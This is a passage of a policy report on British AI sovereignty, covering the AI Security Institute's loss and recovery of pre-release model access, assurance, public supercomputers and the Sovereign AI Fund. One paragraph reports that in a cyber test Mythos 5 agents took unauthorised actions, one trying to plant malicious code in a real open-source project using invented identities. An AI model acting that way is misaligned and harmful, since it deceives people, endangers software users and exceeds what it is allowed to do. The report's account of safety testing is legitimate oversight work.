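The order cut off American customers along with everyone else, which gave American companies and members of Congress a direct reason to object. If developers learn to check nationality, a future order could leave Americans unaffected and so be easier to sustain. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Washington to develop a standard process and more proportionate remedies. That would be better for most users, but more precise controls would also make it easier to exclude only foreigners.

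The pressure that brought Fable 5 back was weaker for Mythos 5, which had far fewer users. ENISA was still waiting for Mythos 5 two months after Fable 5 returned. Testers are an even smaller group, and a company loses no sales when it withholds an unreleased model from AISI. Its customers may never find out. Commercial pressure therefore gave British testers little protection when the White House asked developers that autumn to withhold new models from them.

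## September and October 2026: new models withheld from British testers

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general sale and Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved organisations in the United States. The AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models.

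### The Mythos 5.1 refusal

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5.1 lets vetted researchers do security and biology work that Fable 5.1 blocks. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes Anthropic's launch post, in which the company limited Mythos 5.1 to "a set of US organisations" and said it was working with the US government to add partners in the US and abroad.

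The Financial Times reported the refusal about a week later, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised it at Prime Minister's Questions. Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep Britain safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, gave its account in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that he told Byrne "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", so Anthropic had not singled out the institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, had already complained on 7 September that the institute took almost two months to respond to a request to meet his committee and then offered a date when MPs would be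 away.

That does not explain why the company excluded foreign testers. Ticong points out that Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations too, after a US government review, but the institute could still test it. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* blames the White House request. That explanation would make sense if officials had made the request before September, but its date is not public, and Politico's report came more than three weeks after the launch.

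The institute's failed cyber test that summer is another possible reason. Ticong reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. A human rejected the code. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations. It may have been reluctant to give the same testers the next version so soon, but that is speculation.

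### The White House request

The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, reportedly made the request. ITPro links it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Politico published its story two days later.

The White House had asked for a delay, though some reports called it a ban. If a company planned to launch a model four weeks after finishing it, British testers would still have a week before launch if the American review took three weeks, but no time if it lasted until the launch.

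| Point | Who confirms it |
|---|---|
| The institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 when it was released | De Zoete, in his letter to Byrne |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait | Two unnamed people who spoke to Politico, one a senior American official, and an unnamed British official who spoke to Bloomberg |
| OpenAI withheld a model because of the request | No public confirmation |
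| The institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October | Narayan, in a public speech |
| Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 | Never explained |
| Washington's reason for restoring access | Known only from accounts that credit British lobbying |

The Indian Express notes that ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. Narayan said in October that Britain had worked to "retain" access, wording that let him avoid admitting any loss.

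### America's case for going first

Mint reported that the senior American official told Politico the White House wanted to review new models and secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. A model that can find unknown flaws in common software could help its user break into the computers of a power company or a bank, so it makes sense to give defenders time to fix those flaws before more people can use the model.

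At a congressional hearing in June, Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cyber security, said that finding a serious unknown flaw had until recently taken skilled researchers months. He argued that the federal government "cannot be the last to understand" what these models can do (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The September request followed much the same principle as Trump's June executive order, which put the US government ahead of its partners.

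Britain would probably want to test the models first too if a British company had built them. The institute had also just had an accident, and giving more people access to a version without safeguards increases the risk of theft or another accident.

However, this reasoning supports a short delay for models with new hacking abilities much better than it supports a general rule. American and British testers could work on a closed model at the same time, since neither needs a copy of it. Keeping the institute out could also delay fixes that protect Americans, because British testers have found flaws in these companies' models, which the companies then fixed.

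The official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the beginning of September. The two accounts could be consistent if American agencies had finished reviewing Astra first, but outsiders cannot check because the administration has declined to publish its AI security framework. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations on the left and the right jointly asked for the framework to be published. If the framework sets a time limit for the American review, publishing it could also help Britain to plan.

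### What a tester loses by waiting

Early testing gives a government time to prepare. Narayan said in his October speech that the government's central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses in public systems from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. If testers receive a model two weeks before launch and find on the first day that it can exploit a flaw in a government website, officials working at that speed could fix the flaw about six days before launch. If testers make the same discovery on launch day, the website stays vulnerable for about eight days while other people can use the model.

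Testers also lose access to versions that are never on sale. In September 2025 Anthropic said that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development and in non-public configurations, along with internal security information. The researchers had also worked with data from its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs in a simulation, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5, though it cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. The institute had seen Mythos 5 misbehave on the live internet and was well placed to check whether the new version was better. Without access to it, Britain had to rely on Anthropic's figures.

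Waiting also weakens a tester's influence on the launch. Anthropic changed its defences in response to earlier findings. It can still adjust a closed model's filters after release, but by then customers are using the model and anyone looking for a weakness has had a chance to find it. Delaying a launch is also easier than withdrawing a product already in use.

De Zoete told the committee in writing that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", so it can miss one model and still know what the most advanced ones can do. This is a good argument about hacking ability, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview in the institute's tests that spring. It is much weaker for safeguards, because each company builds its own and testers learn little about Anthropic's filters by breaking OpenAI's.

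The AI Security Institute can still learn a lot as a paying customer. It could buy access to Fable 5.1, attack the safeguards as a criminal with an ordinary account would, and measure how long they lasted. This would realistically test the product on sale, though the company might close the account if it noticed thousands of suspicious prompts. Other research needs only normal use. For example, RealityTest, which the institute published in June, measures in five languages whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. But British testers could not buy Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it to anyone outside the United States.

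### How access came back

The Politico story appeared in an awkward week for Burnham, because Britain needed a favour from a US administration whose AI policy it was trying to change. He was in New York for the UN General Assembly, presenting Britain as an "honest broker" that could help countries agree on "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI. Trump, whom he met there, dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

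The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed course after lobbying by Narayan. The next day, in a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan described several weeks of work with the US government and the developers. This work included talks at the UN and a meeting of leading AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report, says Narayan credited the King's meeting with helping to secure the breakthrough. The meeting gave ministers a chance to talk to several executives at once.

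The institute's usefulness probably helped, although the evidence is indirect. Companies get free specialist help in finding flaws, and Washington gets a second opinion from a body with a much larger budget than its own. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that weekend that Britain was the best country to lead on global AI regulation. That suggests some goodwill in the American industry, but he was talking about rules, not access to models.

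It is unclear how fully access returned. Narayan named Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had announced on 30 September with restricted access. This test is weak evidence that the request had ended, because Politico had reported a request to OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. The institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, shortly before its release, is much stronger evidence. An equally clear example from Anthropic, whose refusal began the dispute, would be stronger still.

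The government seldom gives such examples. In January an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute access to their latest models before release, and Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". Yet the Cabinet Office publicised the test of GPT-6 Astra when journalists asked about Mythos 5.1, and Narayan publicised the test of Gemini 4 Argon. If ministers name models only when they have good news, the public can learn about refusals only from leaks. A routine list, published some months after each release, would be fairer and would not have to reveal findings.

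The length of the interruption is uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But the institute had already been without Mythos 5.1 for 23 days when the Politico story appeared, and Narayan's announcement did not make clear whether the institute ever received it.

Narayan was cautious about how long the new arrangement would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was very confident, though, that the institute would be able to test the latest generation. Bloomberg described the change as the reversal of a policy, but Narayan's remarks are also consistent with the White House having only finished its review of that autumn's models. In that case, the delay could return with the next generation. The GPT-6.2 Astra test is some evidence against this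 second explanation, though American agencies may have examined that model first.

As models get better at breaking into well-defended networks, the American government will also have more reason to secure its own networks before anyone else sees the models. British access is therefore least certain for the models that the institute most needs to test.

### Does skill earn access?

British ministers attribute the institute's access to its skill at testing. Sceptics reply that skill without leverage leaves Britain dependent on another government's permission.

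The events of the autumn fit the sceptics' view better. The institute's testers were as capable in September as in June, but they no longer had the same access. Their accident in the summer may have damaged their reputation, but OpenAI still trusted them with GPT-6 Astra at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

Still, American permission does not explain why the institute has done better than other foreign bodies. EU testers got Mythos 5 later than the institute did, even though the EU is a far larger market than Britain. The institute's skill is a plausible reason, but Britain's long intelligence partnership with the United States may matter just as much.

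The institute's skill at testing probably gives Washington and the companies a reason to include it, but in September at least one company excluded it anyway. Better testing alone is unlikely to prevent another interruption in access, but the institute would have had a weaker case for getting its access back if it had nothing useful to offer.

The day after Narayan's speech, MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they worked with the institute, then heard from the institute itself, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In its November report, the committee listed the lack of a legal power to obtain models as one of ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks.

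### A "second act" in assurance

Much of the work Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose for the institute is in assurance, meaning independent checks on whether an AI system is safe and does what its seller claims.

For example, a water company might want an AI system to help run its pumps. The institute would help set the requirements for testing it. The UK Accreditation Service would certify firms able to meet them, and the water company would hire one. The firm could use Inspect, the institute's free testing software, to examine the system with the settings the water company planned to use. Nobody would need an unreleased model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call this "sovereign assurance" because British firms would do the testing.

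They also see a business opportunity. The assurance industry already provides 12,500 British jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and the government estimated in a 2025 plan that this could reach nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. The committee also thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of assurance. The forecast looks ambitious, since the industry would have to grow almost twentyfold within a few years and the government's fund for new assurance technology is only £11 million.

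Open-weight models would give British testers more work, and no foreign government could interrupt it once the weights were public. According to MLex, a senior official at the institute warned that these models would match Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber at hacking within months.

The main objection is that these tests would usually come too late to give the warning that early access provides. A product must exist before an assurance firm can check it, and open-weight models have generally gained new hacking abilities several months after the closed ones. Assurance would not remove the dependence on American developers either. If the water company's system used a closed American model, the developer could replace that model a month after the test, and the assurance firm would have to test the system again.

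The institute could also spread its staff too thinly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise against turning it into a research funder, although it has already run the Alignment Project. Recruitment could suffer, and specialists who came to study unreleased models might not stay to write testing requirements for water companies. If the institute helped British testing firms grow, it might be reluctant to set standards that few of them could meet.

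The proposal is still worthwhile because hospitals and water companies need reliable tests whether or not the US government delays the next frontier model. A small team at the institute could write the requirements and leave the testing to outside firms. Most of the institute's specialists could then keep testing frontier models, and switch to open-weight models and products already on sale whenever a developer withheld a new model.

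## Public supercomputers and the Sovereign AI Fund

Open-weight models protect a country from losing access to foreign AI only if it has computers to run them on. The British government has paid for several public supercomputers and plans more. It is also buying stakes in British AI and chip companies, partly because it believes other countries will hesitate to cut off a supplier they need.

### The machines

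Isambard-AI in Bristol is the main machine in the AIRR. It cost £225 million, and the University of Bristol's supercomputing centre built it with the American companies HPE and Nvidia, according to BriCS's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Cambridge had the other early machine, Dawn, and in June 2026 launched an upgrade called Zenith, which Hazell says is about six times as powerful.

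Two planned machines with the same headline price are easy to confuse. One is a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, mainly for scientific simulations but also for AI. The other is a new AIRR system that will combine several kinds of AI chip.

| Machine | Cost | Suppliers | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | £225 million | HPE and Nvidia | Running |
| Zenith, Cambridge | £36 million | Dell and AMD | Running since June 2026 |
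| National supercomputer, Edinburgh | Up to £750 million | Not known | Due in 2027 |
| New AIRR system | £750 million | Not known | Due in 2030 |

DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) set a target of raising the AIRR's capacity twentyfold by 2030, for just over £1 billion. It also forecast that demand for frontier AI compute would rise 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. Even if that forecast is ten times too high, Britain's public compute will shrink relative to what the leading developers use. The expansion makes more sense as a way to supply scientists, testers and small companies than as an attempt to keep up with OpenAI.

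For compute, DSIT defines sovereignty as the ability "to act independently and effectively where it matters most". In practice, this means machines in Britain that the government can direct to national priorities. Isambard-AI meets this definition, although its processors are American. The US government could block future sales, but the processors already in Bristol would keep working until they broke or became obsolete. That protection lasts only a few years. In July 2025, DSIT warned that most of the country's public research systems would reach the end of their life within 18 months.

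### Who gets time on them

The roadmap divides AIRR time into three tracks. The first, for general use, supports fairly short projects by universities, companies and public bodies. The second is for larger scientific programmes in fields chosen by ministers, such as fusion and medical research. The third gives the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit their own capacity, which they allocate as they see fit. DSIT described its approach as "inclusivity, but not equality", meaning that anyone may apply but most computing time will go to a few ambitious projects. It did not say what share each track would get.

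Start-ups alone have requested more computing time than Isambard-AI, the largest of the public machines, could supply in a year. By June 2026 the Sovereign AI Fund had received over 200 applications in three months for a total of more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI's 5,400 processors would supply about 47 million GPU-hours a year if they all ran without interruption. Granting every application would have taken the whole machine about 17 months, leaving nothing for researchers or the institute.

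That comparison probably exaggerates the shortage. The time is free, so applicants have little reason to ask for less than they might use. Some may want to spread their time over more than a year, and the AIRR has other machines. But the average request was for about 335,000 GPU-hours, a third of the start-up maximum, so the total is not explained by a few very large requests.

The fund responded by doubling the compute available to its start-ups, but did not publish the amount before or after the increase. Unless new machines supply the extra computing time, other research will have less.

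### What Isambard-AI could train

The time a training run takes depends on its size and the speed of the machine:

T = C / (N × s × u)

Here C is the total number of operations in the run, N is the number of processors, s is each processor's maximum speed, and u is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. For Isambard-AI, N is 5,400. Reasonable values are 10¹⁵ operations a second for s and 40 per cent for u, which is well below 100 per cent because processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The whole machine then performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

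At that speed, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025 by outside estimates, would take more than seven years, and the model would be out of date before it was finished. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to common estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023, would take about three and a half months.

Both results assume that the machine does nothing else, never breaks down and runs as efficiently on one huge job as on many small ones. They also leave out the experiments that developers run before the main training and the further training afterwards. A real project would therefore take longer. The assumed speed per processor gives the machine a maximum of 5.4 exaFLOPs, while the official figure for the AIRR in 2025 was 21. The official figure is presumably higher because it is based on the chips' top speed on less precise arithmetic, which developers can use for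 only part of the work.

If the AIRR becomes twenty times faster by 2030, the whole network could complete the larger run in four to five months. By then, it would match the frontier of five years earlier.

Smaller projects look much more realistic. A start-up can receive up to one million GPU-hours, which is about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the same assumptions, or nearly eight days' use of the entire machine. That is almost six times the compute needed for the 72 models in the poisoning study. A company could use it to train a capable specialist model in biology, but not a model that rivals Claude.

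### How the Sovereign AI Fund works

The £500 million fund invests like a venture capital firm, buying small stakes in young companies in the hope that a few big successes will pay for the failures. It also offers help that a private investor could not. The terms in this table come from the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* and from the fund's website, where it advertises for founders.

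| Support | What the company gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Typically £1 million to £10 million | A share of the company |
| Compute | Up to 1 million GPU-hours, free | In some cases, a right of first refusal |
| Research awards and contracts | Up to £10 million | Datasets and other research assets, or products for government |
| Visas | A decision within one working day, and ten free visas at first | Specialists working in Britain |

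A right of first refusal gives the fund a chance to invest before the company offers the same stake to someone else. If a start-up trains a successful model on Isambard-AI and then raises money, the taxpayer can share in the gain. The fund agreed such rights with "a number of" the first six companies to receive compute, so at least one may have received compute without giving anything comparable in return.

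Those six companies show that the fund interprets its purpose broadly. Prima Mente studies brain diseases, Twig Bio designs microbes for manufacturing, and Odyssey builds models that simulate the physical world. Cursive works on agents that learn from use, and Cosine is training a coding model for defence and regulated industries. Doubleword makes software that lets organisations run AI models on their own secure machines, so it is the most directly useful of the six to a hospital worried about losing a foreign AI service.

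Callosum, a London company founded by two Cambridge PhDs, received the first equity investment. Its software makes different kinds of chip work together on one task. That could reduce dependence on Nvidia, because customers who can mix chips from several makers can more easily replace any one of them. The second investment went to Ineffable Intelligence, led by David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind. Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company* (2026) says the company is developing algorithms that learn by trial and error, and that the government will not disclose how much it invested.

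By early August the fund had backed 11 companies, five of them with equity, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). The fifth to receive equity was OLIX, which designs chips for inference. In November the fund invested in Fractile, which also designs inference chips, and in the defence company Agon, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026).

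Before the fund opened, the Sovereign AI Unit had put £8 million into OpenBind, a project to create a large open dataset on how proteins bind to potential drugs. In its roadmap, DSIT also listed partnerships with Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere among the unit's first projects, and said they would give Britain a "stake" in frontier AI. The memorandum with Anthropic did not give Britain a vote in the company's decisions, and nothing since has done so.

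### New money and early results

In mid-October 2026 ministers promised the fund another £60 million. The Budget later that month confirmed this as part of £140 million for Sovereign AI. The other £80 million will go to a scheme that pays companies to develop products the government needs. The fund will also expand into "physical and industrial AI", such as robotics. The trade body techUK, whose members could benefit from the money, had asked for more spending on the product-development scheme, but its *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls the total "modest by global AI investment standards". Fractile alone raised more than £500 million from investors in November.

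It is too early to judge the fund by its returns, and there are few measured results. The most specific concerns Doubleword. Hazell, whose centre runs Isambard-AI, says Doubleword runs models on the machine at 90 to 95 per cent below the cost of other leading providers and starts them up 70 times faster, but does not say which providers or models the comparison covers. Doubleword also gets its processor time free, so the saving means little unless the calculation includes a realistic price for that time.

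The government mostly reports how many companies it has backed and how much they are worth. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* values Fractile at over £5 billion. That valuation shows that private investors believe in the company, but not that the fund made a difference. Fractile had already raised £165 million in May without the fund's equity. If the fund invested £10 million, the top of its usual range, it supplied at most 2 per cent of the November round and owns about 0.2 per cent of the company.

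### The AI Hardware Plan

DSIT published its plan for chips on 8 June 2026, four days before the American export order. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) adds up to just over £1.1 billion:

- £750 million for the new AIRR system
- £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank for a venture fund run by Playground Global, an American investor
- £120 million for research and for testing new hardware
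- £80 million for skills
- £18 million for hardware security

Much of this was probably not new, because the July 2025 roadmap had already set aside about £750 million to expand the AIRR from 2027, and the new system appears to be the result of that funding.

The most original part is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet if it turns out to work. DSIT set aside £150 million of the supercomputer's budget to buy new inference chips this way, up from an earlier £100 million, and planned to choose the suppliers that summer. Another £250 million will buy other specialised chips later. A young chip company faces years of costs before its first sale, and the government's commitment helps it persuade investors that it will have a buyer.

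Raconteur points out that the plan does not require the government to buy the chips from UK-based companies. That lets the government buy the best chips available, which researchers need, but it weakens the claim that the purchase builds national capability.

Cheap inference chips would be useful in another crisis like June's, because they could lower the cost of keeping an open-weight model ready for public services. They would do little to help Britain train its own model.

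### Would chips give Britain leverage?

Ministers also expect the chips to protect Britain's access to other countries' technology. "Countries that build chips will build leverage," Narayan said when the fund invested in OLIX. DSIT calls this being an "indispensable partner", a phrase similar to Kendall's "keystone". The reasoning is that if American companies need a British product, an American government that cuts Britain off from AI models risks losing that product in return.

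This can work only if the product is hard to replace, the British government can withhold it, and its loss would hurt soon enough to affect the dispute.

| British product | Who depends on it now | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Arm's processor designs | Makers of almost every smartphone and many AI servers | A Japanese owner, and customers who already hold current designs |
| Inference chips from Fractile and OLIX | Hardly anyone yet | Foreign factories and much larger rivals |
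| Oriole Networks' optical links for data centres | Few customers until a wider launch in 2027 | Competing ways to connect chips |
| CHERI, which builds security into processors | Organisations testing it | Openly published designs, which nobody can withhold |

Arm is by far the strongest candidate. Britain already licenses some technology exports, so ministers might be able to restrict Arm's new designs. But if they did so in response to another American order, British users would lose the AI models the same day, while phone makers would keep producing chips from the designs they had and might not feel the loss for a year or more. The threat would also encourage Arm's customers to move to RISC-V, a free alternative, so Britain could probably use it only once.

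The export order of June 2026 tested the theory. It applied to every foreign country, including Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the machines that print them. Both are far harder to replace as hardware suppliers than Britain, but neither got an exemption. Officials drafting an emergency order in a few days may not consider which countries supply essential hardware. Leverage is more likely to work in slower disputes, such as trade talks.

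### Who makes the chips, and who could buy the companies

Britain designs advanced chips but does not manufacture them. DSIT acknowledges that the most advanced factories are in a few places abroad and that small companies struggle to get access to them. Britain's larger chip factories do more specialised work, and the two owners DSIT names, Seagate and Vishay, are multinationals. DSIT's answer is a "trusted network" of manufacturing partners, which will help start-ups, but the most advanced factories will still be abroad.

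A company that depends on a foreign factory can lose access to it. In 2020 the United States stopped Taiwanese factories from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei, on the grounds that the factories used American technology. Britain is a US ally and is unlikely to face the same treatment, but the case shows that a good chip design gives its owner little power without a factory to make the chips.

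Foreign companies can also buy British chip designers, as the Japanese group SoftBank did with Arm in 2016 and Graphcore, then Britain's best-known AI chip start-up, in 2024. Narayan told the Financial Times that he wanted the value of British-founded technology to stay in Britain and mentioned Arm as a concern, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions*.

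The main legal protection is the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block or undo takeovers in sensitive industries, including AI and computer hardware. In 2022 they used it to make a Chinese-owned company sell most of its stake in Britain's largest chip factory, at Newport in Wales. Vishay, an American company, eventually bought it. Ministers can use the Act to stop a hostile state from taking control of a company, but they would find it much harder to refuse an American or Japanese buyer offering jobs and investment.

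The fund's terms add little protection. Its launch announcement mentions no veto over a later sale, and a right of first refusal on new investment does not prevent a sale. Stakes of a fraction of a per cent give the fund almost no influence. Recipients also do not have to be wholly British. The Cabinet Office describes them as anchored in the UK if their founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large part of their staff are there. Odyssey has operations in California, and Fractile's investors include CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company.

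Ministers could attach conditions to the larger awards. For example, a company that used a million free GPU-hours might have to leave a copy of the resulting model with the government, which could keep running it if the company were sold. Some founders would refuse because the condition would make their company less attractive to buyers.

### Separate announcements or a strategy?

UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 British AI businesses, argued before the Budget that the government had good individual programmes but no plan to connect them. In ITPro's *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*, its chief executive, Tim Flagg, called the programmes "building blocks" and asked the chancellor to fund a single strategy. UKAI's members would receive some of that money, but the independent Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, had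 reached a similar conclusion in July, calling for an AI sovereignty plan with clear responsibility for decisions.

The government had already partly accepted the criticism. In the Hardware Plan, DSIT admitted that its support for chips had been "individually strong but fragmented" and set out a path for companies from research to large sales. A start-up could develop a chip with a grant, test it at a public laboratory, sell it to the AIRR and then raise money from the Sovereign AI Fund. This is an improvement, and it answers the criticism for the chip industry.

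Neither the roadmap nor the Hardware Plan specifies which public services, such as hospitals, must keep running if their AI supplier withdraws, or which machines and model they would use. The government could use those decisions to work out how much public compute Britain needs. It has set a target for 2030 but has not published a calculation of what the country would use that compute for in an emergency.

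### Security or subsidy?

A sceptic could say that the fund is ordinary industrial policy and that ministers mention security because it makes subsidies easier to defend. The official announcements partly support this view. They promise jobs and "good growth in every postcode" as prominently as any protection from foreign suppliers, and a company designing microbes for industrial ingredients seems unlikely to help in a dispute over access to AI.

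James Wise, who chairs the unit, said it would invest on commercial terms so that taxpayers are rewarded for the risk they take. "We are … not a grant-making institution," he wrote in February 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government’s £500m sovereign AI fund bids to commercialise research* (2026).

That is a good answer for the equity stakes, but it works less well for the rest, since the fund gives compute away and its website lists grants among its benefits. If similar processors rent for about £2 an hour, a full allocation is worth £2 million. The government also said it had £282 million to support start-ups' research and development, more than half the fund's headline size.

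Wise's commercial approach can also conflict with the security aim. Suppose an American company offers ten times what the fund paid for its stake in a British chip designer. The fund should accept if its priority is making money for taxpayers, but refuse if its priority is keeping the technology British. It has not said publicly which aim would come first. Security should probably take priority for Agon, a defence supplier. It matters less for a drug-discovery company, and a profitable sale could pay for other investments.

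The government may also become a customer of companies it partly owns. DSIT describes Callosum's work as suited to the kind of mixed-chip system it plans for the AIRR. Buying Callosum's software would be a sensible use of the investment if the software were the best available, but officials would have to judge it against products from companies in which the fund has no stake.

### How much goes to safety and testing?

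Very little of this money is clearly for AI safety. The Hardware Plan's £18 million for hardware security is less than 2 per cent of the total, and it will pay for work such as preventing memory errors that hackers exploit. This work is valuable for cyber security but does not test what an AI model can do. The plan's £120 million for innovation includes at least £20 million for a laboratory that evaluates chips rather than AI models.

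The Sovereign AI Fund lists "Trust, Safety & Assurance" as one of its five priority sectors but gives no budget for it. None of the recipients described above has safety testing as its main business. The fund could change that by backing the kind of British assurance firms that Cavanaugh and Camilleri want, which would also have customers in the UK.

Most public money for safety goes through other programmes. The October package gave the AI Security Institute an extra £120 million, nearly as much as Sovereign AI received. techUK counts over £415 million for AI security as a whole, including biosecurity and cyber defence.

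The institute also uses its reserved time on the public machines for safety work. A 5 per cent share of Isambard-AI would give it about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, more than twice the most any start-up can get. That would be plenty for testing open-weight models and for experiments like the poisoning study. In the roadmap, DSIT guaranteed the institute access but not a specific amount, so the institute's share could shrink as more start-ups and scientists compete for the same processors.

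## Should Britain build its own model?

In a letter dated July 2026 and made public on 19 October, the Council for Science and Technology warned Kanishka Narayan that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little power to shape the technology. CNA reports that the council asked for a single person in government to coordinate policy on AI sovereignty, for investment in skills, data and computing, and for tests of AI systems in national security, health and education. It wanted Britain to keep access to the most advanced foreign systems while developing some capabilities of its own. It also suggested exploring a publicly governed British model that researchers, start-ups and public services could use.

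The idea goes back at least to February 2023, when BT's chief data and AI officer told MPs that Britain needed its own large language model, nicknamed BritGPT. Tech Monitor's *Rishi Sunak declines to back calls for UK sovereign AI model* reports that Sunak would not commit to the idea and wanted advice from his new £100 million taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Security Institute, which tests other developers' models instead of building a British one.

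The government did not immediately comment on the council's letter. It had already set out a cautious position in *L Leong to B Kidron re AI Debate*, a letter from Lord Leong to the peer Beeban Kidron. Leong wrote that no country could fully replicate the AI supply chain, and that Britain should build resilience where it mattered most "rather than seeking total self-reliance". The council's proposal is compatible with this, because it also assumes that Britain will keep using foreign models. Burnham has gone some way towards appointing a single lead by bringing Narayan into cabinet. But Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026) notes that Lord Vallance's AI Taskforce reports directly to the prime minister, so there are now two leads.

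George Williamson, who runs the Alan Turing Institute, wants Britain to own smaller models. He doubts that Britain can match the largest laboratories' funding but thinks it can create models that start-ups could use, according to UA.News' *ATI head urges Britain to develop its own AI*, which relays The Guardian. He argues that defence, health and critical infrastructure should not rely solely on systems the state cannot check or control. KultureGeek's *IA souveraine* notes that a specialised model can be cheaper to train and easier to evaluate, since a model that looks for faults in a power grid does not need to write about every subject. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*, reports that the Turing's security research centre had also urged ministers in April to look beyond ever-larger models. The Turing could expect to build some of these models itself,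 so it has an interest in the argument. Specialised models could not replace a general-purpose assistant if Britain lost access to one.

### Four options and their costs

| Option | Likely cost | What Britain would get |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frontier | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, plus a cluster costing $3–5 billion | A model as good as the best American ones, if the project succeeded |
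| Train a smaller national model | About £14–17 million of processor time for a fairly large one; tens of millions of pounds in all | A general-purpose model that is a year or more behind |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Less than $10 million per model | A foreign model with extra training for British needs |
| Keep open-weight models ready to run | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A working substitute if closed models disappear |

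The processor costs in the second row are estimates explained below. The other figures come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who stress that such estimates are uncertain.

Matching the frontier would cost far more than Britain has set aside. DSIT's compute roadmap commits up to £2 billion (about $2.7 billion) to all public computing until 2030. Even if none of that money went to scientists, it would not buy one cluster as large as those the leading developers use. Such a cluster also draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI.

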